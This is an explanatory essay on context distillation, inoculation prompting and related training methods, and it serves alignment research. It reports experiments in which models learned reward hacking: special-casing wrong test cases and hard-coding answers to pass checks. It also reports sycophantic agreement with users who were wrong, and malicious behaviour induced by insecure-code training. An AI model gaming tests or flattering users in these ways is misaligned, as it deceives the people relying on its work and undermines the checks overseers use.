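Σᵧ p(y|c,x) ln [p(y|c,x) / p_θ(y|x)]

where p is the original model, p_θ is the model in training and y is a possible answer. Suppose the instruction is to recommend the cheapest hotel. The model picks the cheapest 90% of the time with the instruction and 40% without it. The loss is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.55, and it falls to zero when the model picks the cheapest hotel 90% of the time without being told to.

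Before distillation, an operator who wanted the quietest hotel could edit one sentence, just as a user of a forward-backward agent can supply a new goal vector. Distillation moves the preference from that sentence into the weights, so a new instruction has to overcome it.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used context distillation to build in a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. This freed space in the model's limited context window. Training on the text of the prompt would have taught the model to expect more text like it, rather than how to behave when given the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) applied the same method to reasoning. The model wrote its steps on a scratch-pad and was then trained on the final answer alone, as in the later work by Yu and colleagues.

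A model distilled to work without extra context can slightly outperform the original model with that context. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% on a maths test without extra context and 77.6% with it. Ordinary context distillation raised the score to 78.5%, and on-policy context distillation raised it to 79.7%.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, is a partial case of distillation. A model receives written safety rules in its prompt, reasons about how they apply to a request, and answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains a model on the reasoning and the answer. The trained model can recall the rules, but it still works out how they apply to each new request. This reasoning should help with unfamiliar requests. If OpenAI changed a rule, however, the model would probably keep recalling the old one until someone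 retrained it or put the new rule in the prompt.

### Does the motive come with the answer?

If a model gives a good answer for a bad reason, training it on that answer might also teach it to reason that way. Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass them all was to write a special case for the wrong one, a form of reward hacking (exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task).

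The researchers first prompted the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It special-cased 28% of the time. They then discarded every hack, checked the remaining answers by hand, and kept 146 honest solutions along with the reasoning that led to them. Finally, they trained the model on these solutions without the prompt.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, although it had trained only on honest solutions. Hacking decreased when the training data kept the hack-encouraging prompt.

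The reasoning probably explains much of this. In the training data, 50% of the reasoning mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. For example, the model was asked to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and noticed that a test expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. It considered a workaround, then wrote the correct function. Training on this reasoning teaches the model to write honest code, but also to think about workarounds unprompted.

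In every model, including GPT-4o-mini, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. Training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often.

Azarbal and Gillioz did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, so their experiment can't show whether training on the answers alone would pass on the motive. Several readers of the post predicted that the effect would mostly disappear without the reasoning. One pointed out that strengthening the reasoning a model writes down is different from strengthening the internal computation that produced the answer, and that the experiment tests only the first. The result comes from one set of coding problems and a multiple-choice version of it.

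Removing hacks from training data is still worthwhile. *Countdown-Code* reports that models can learn reward hacking from distillation data even when only 1% of the examples contain it.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Two teams published the reverse method in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. They took training data that contained bad behaviour and added an instruction to behave that way. When they removed the instruction after training, the models showed less of the behaviour than models trained on the same data without the instruction.

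In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompts instead told it to use capitals, it answered in Spanish without them.

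Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change the model in general. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 5% without the instruction and 95% with it. Training raises the word's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. With the instruction, the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, but it still has to learn the capitals.

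In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In one test, they trained a small Qwen model entirely on code that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. All four instructions that asked for such code led to less hacking and more correct solutions than training without them. With two of the four, the model solved more problems than it had before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts can't alone explain the result.

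In another test, the user in the training data always proposed a correct answer, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. As in CoinRun, where the coin was always beside the wall, the training data didn't separate the intended goal from the simpler one. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this tendency to agree, but "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

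Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, this way of choosing prompts failed because the Qwen model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, and no prompt made it hack before training.

A model may still be capable of the unwanted behaviour even if it no longer shows it by default. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, which normally makes it malicious in unrelated conversations, and used inoculation to prevent this. A prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still make the model malicious, although the prompt contained no request for malice and had not appeared in training.

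Azarbal and colleagues later reversed the reward-hacking experiment in a method called recontextualization. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under a more permissive prompt. The aim is for the model to behave well even when it isn't prompted to.

### Changing the facts after distillation

None of these experiments is a revaluation test, because they change the model's prompt and not what it knows about outcomes.

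The coin-flip model would suit such a test. Researchers could train it on separate texts saying that "flip" means to leave the coin as it is in a certain game, then ask it about that game without restating the rule. This would be transition revaluation. To interpret a failure, they would have to check that the model had learned the new meaning, and compare its immediate answers with those it gave after reasoning. If only the reasoned answers changed, the model would have learned the new rule, but its distilled answers would still reflect the old one.

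Yu and colleagues found that the distilled coin-flip model was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the original, which they consider an advantage. The original improved from 56.1% to 66.8% when the prompt explained that "flip means reverse" and asked for a yes or no. The distilled model no longer needs that explanation, but it might also ignore a prompt that explains "flip" differently.

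Tan and colleagues came closest to testing whether a separately learned fact carries over. They first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts naming these characters worked as inoculations only after this training. The model had used a fact from one round of training in another, but the fact was about a character's behavior, and the experiment did not change the value of any outcome.
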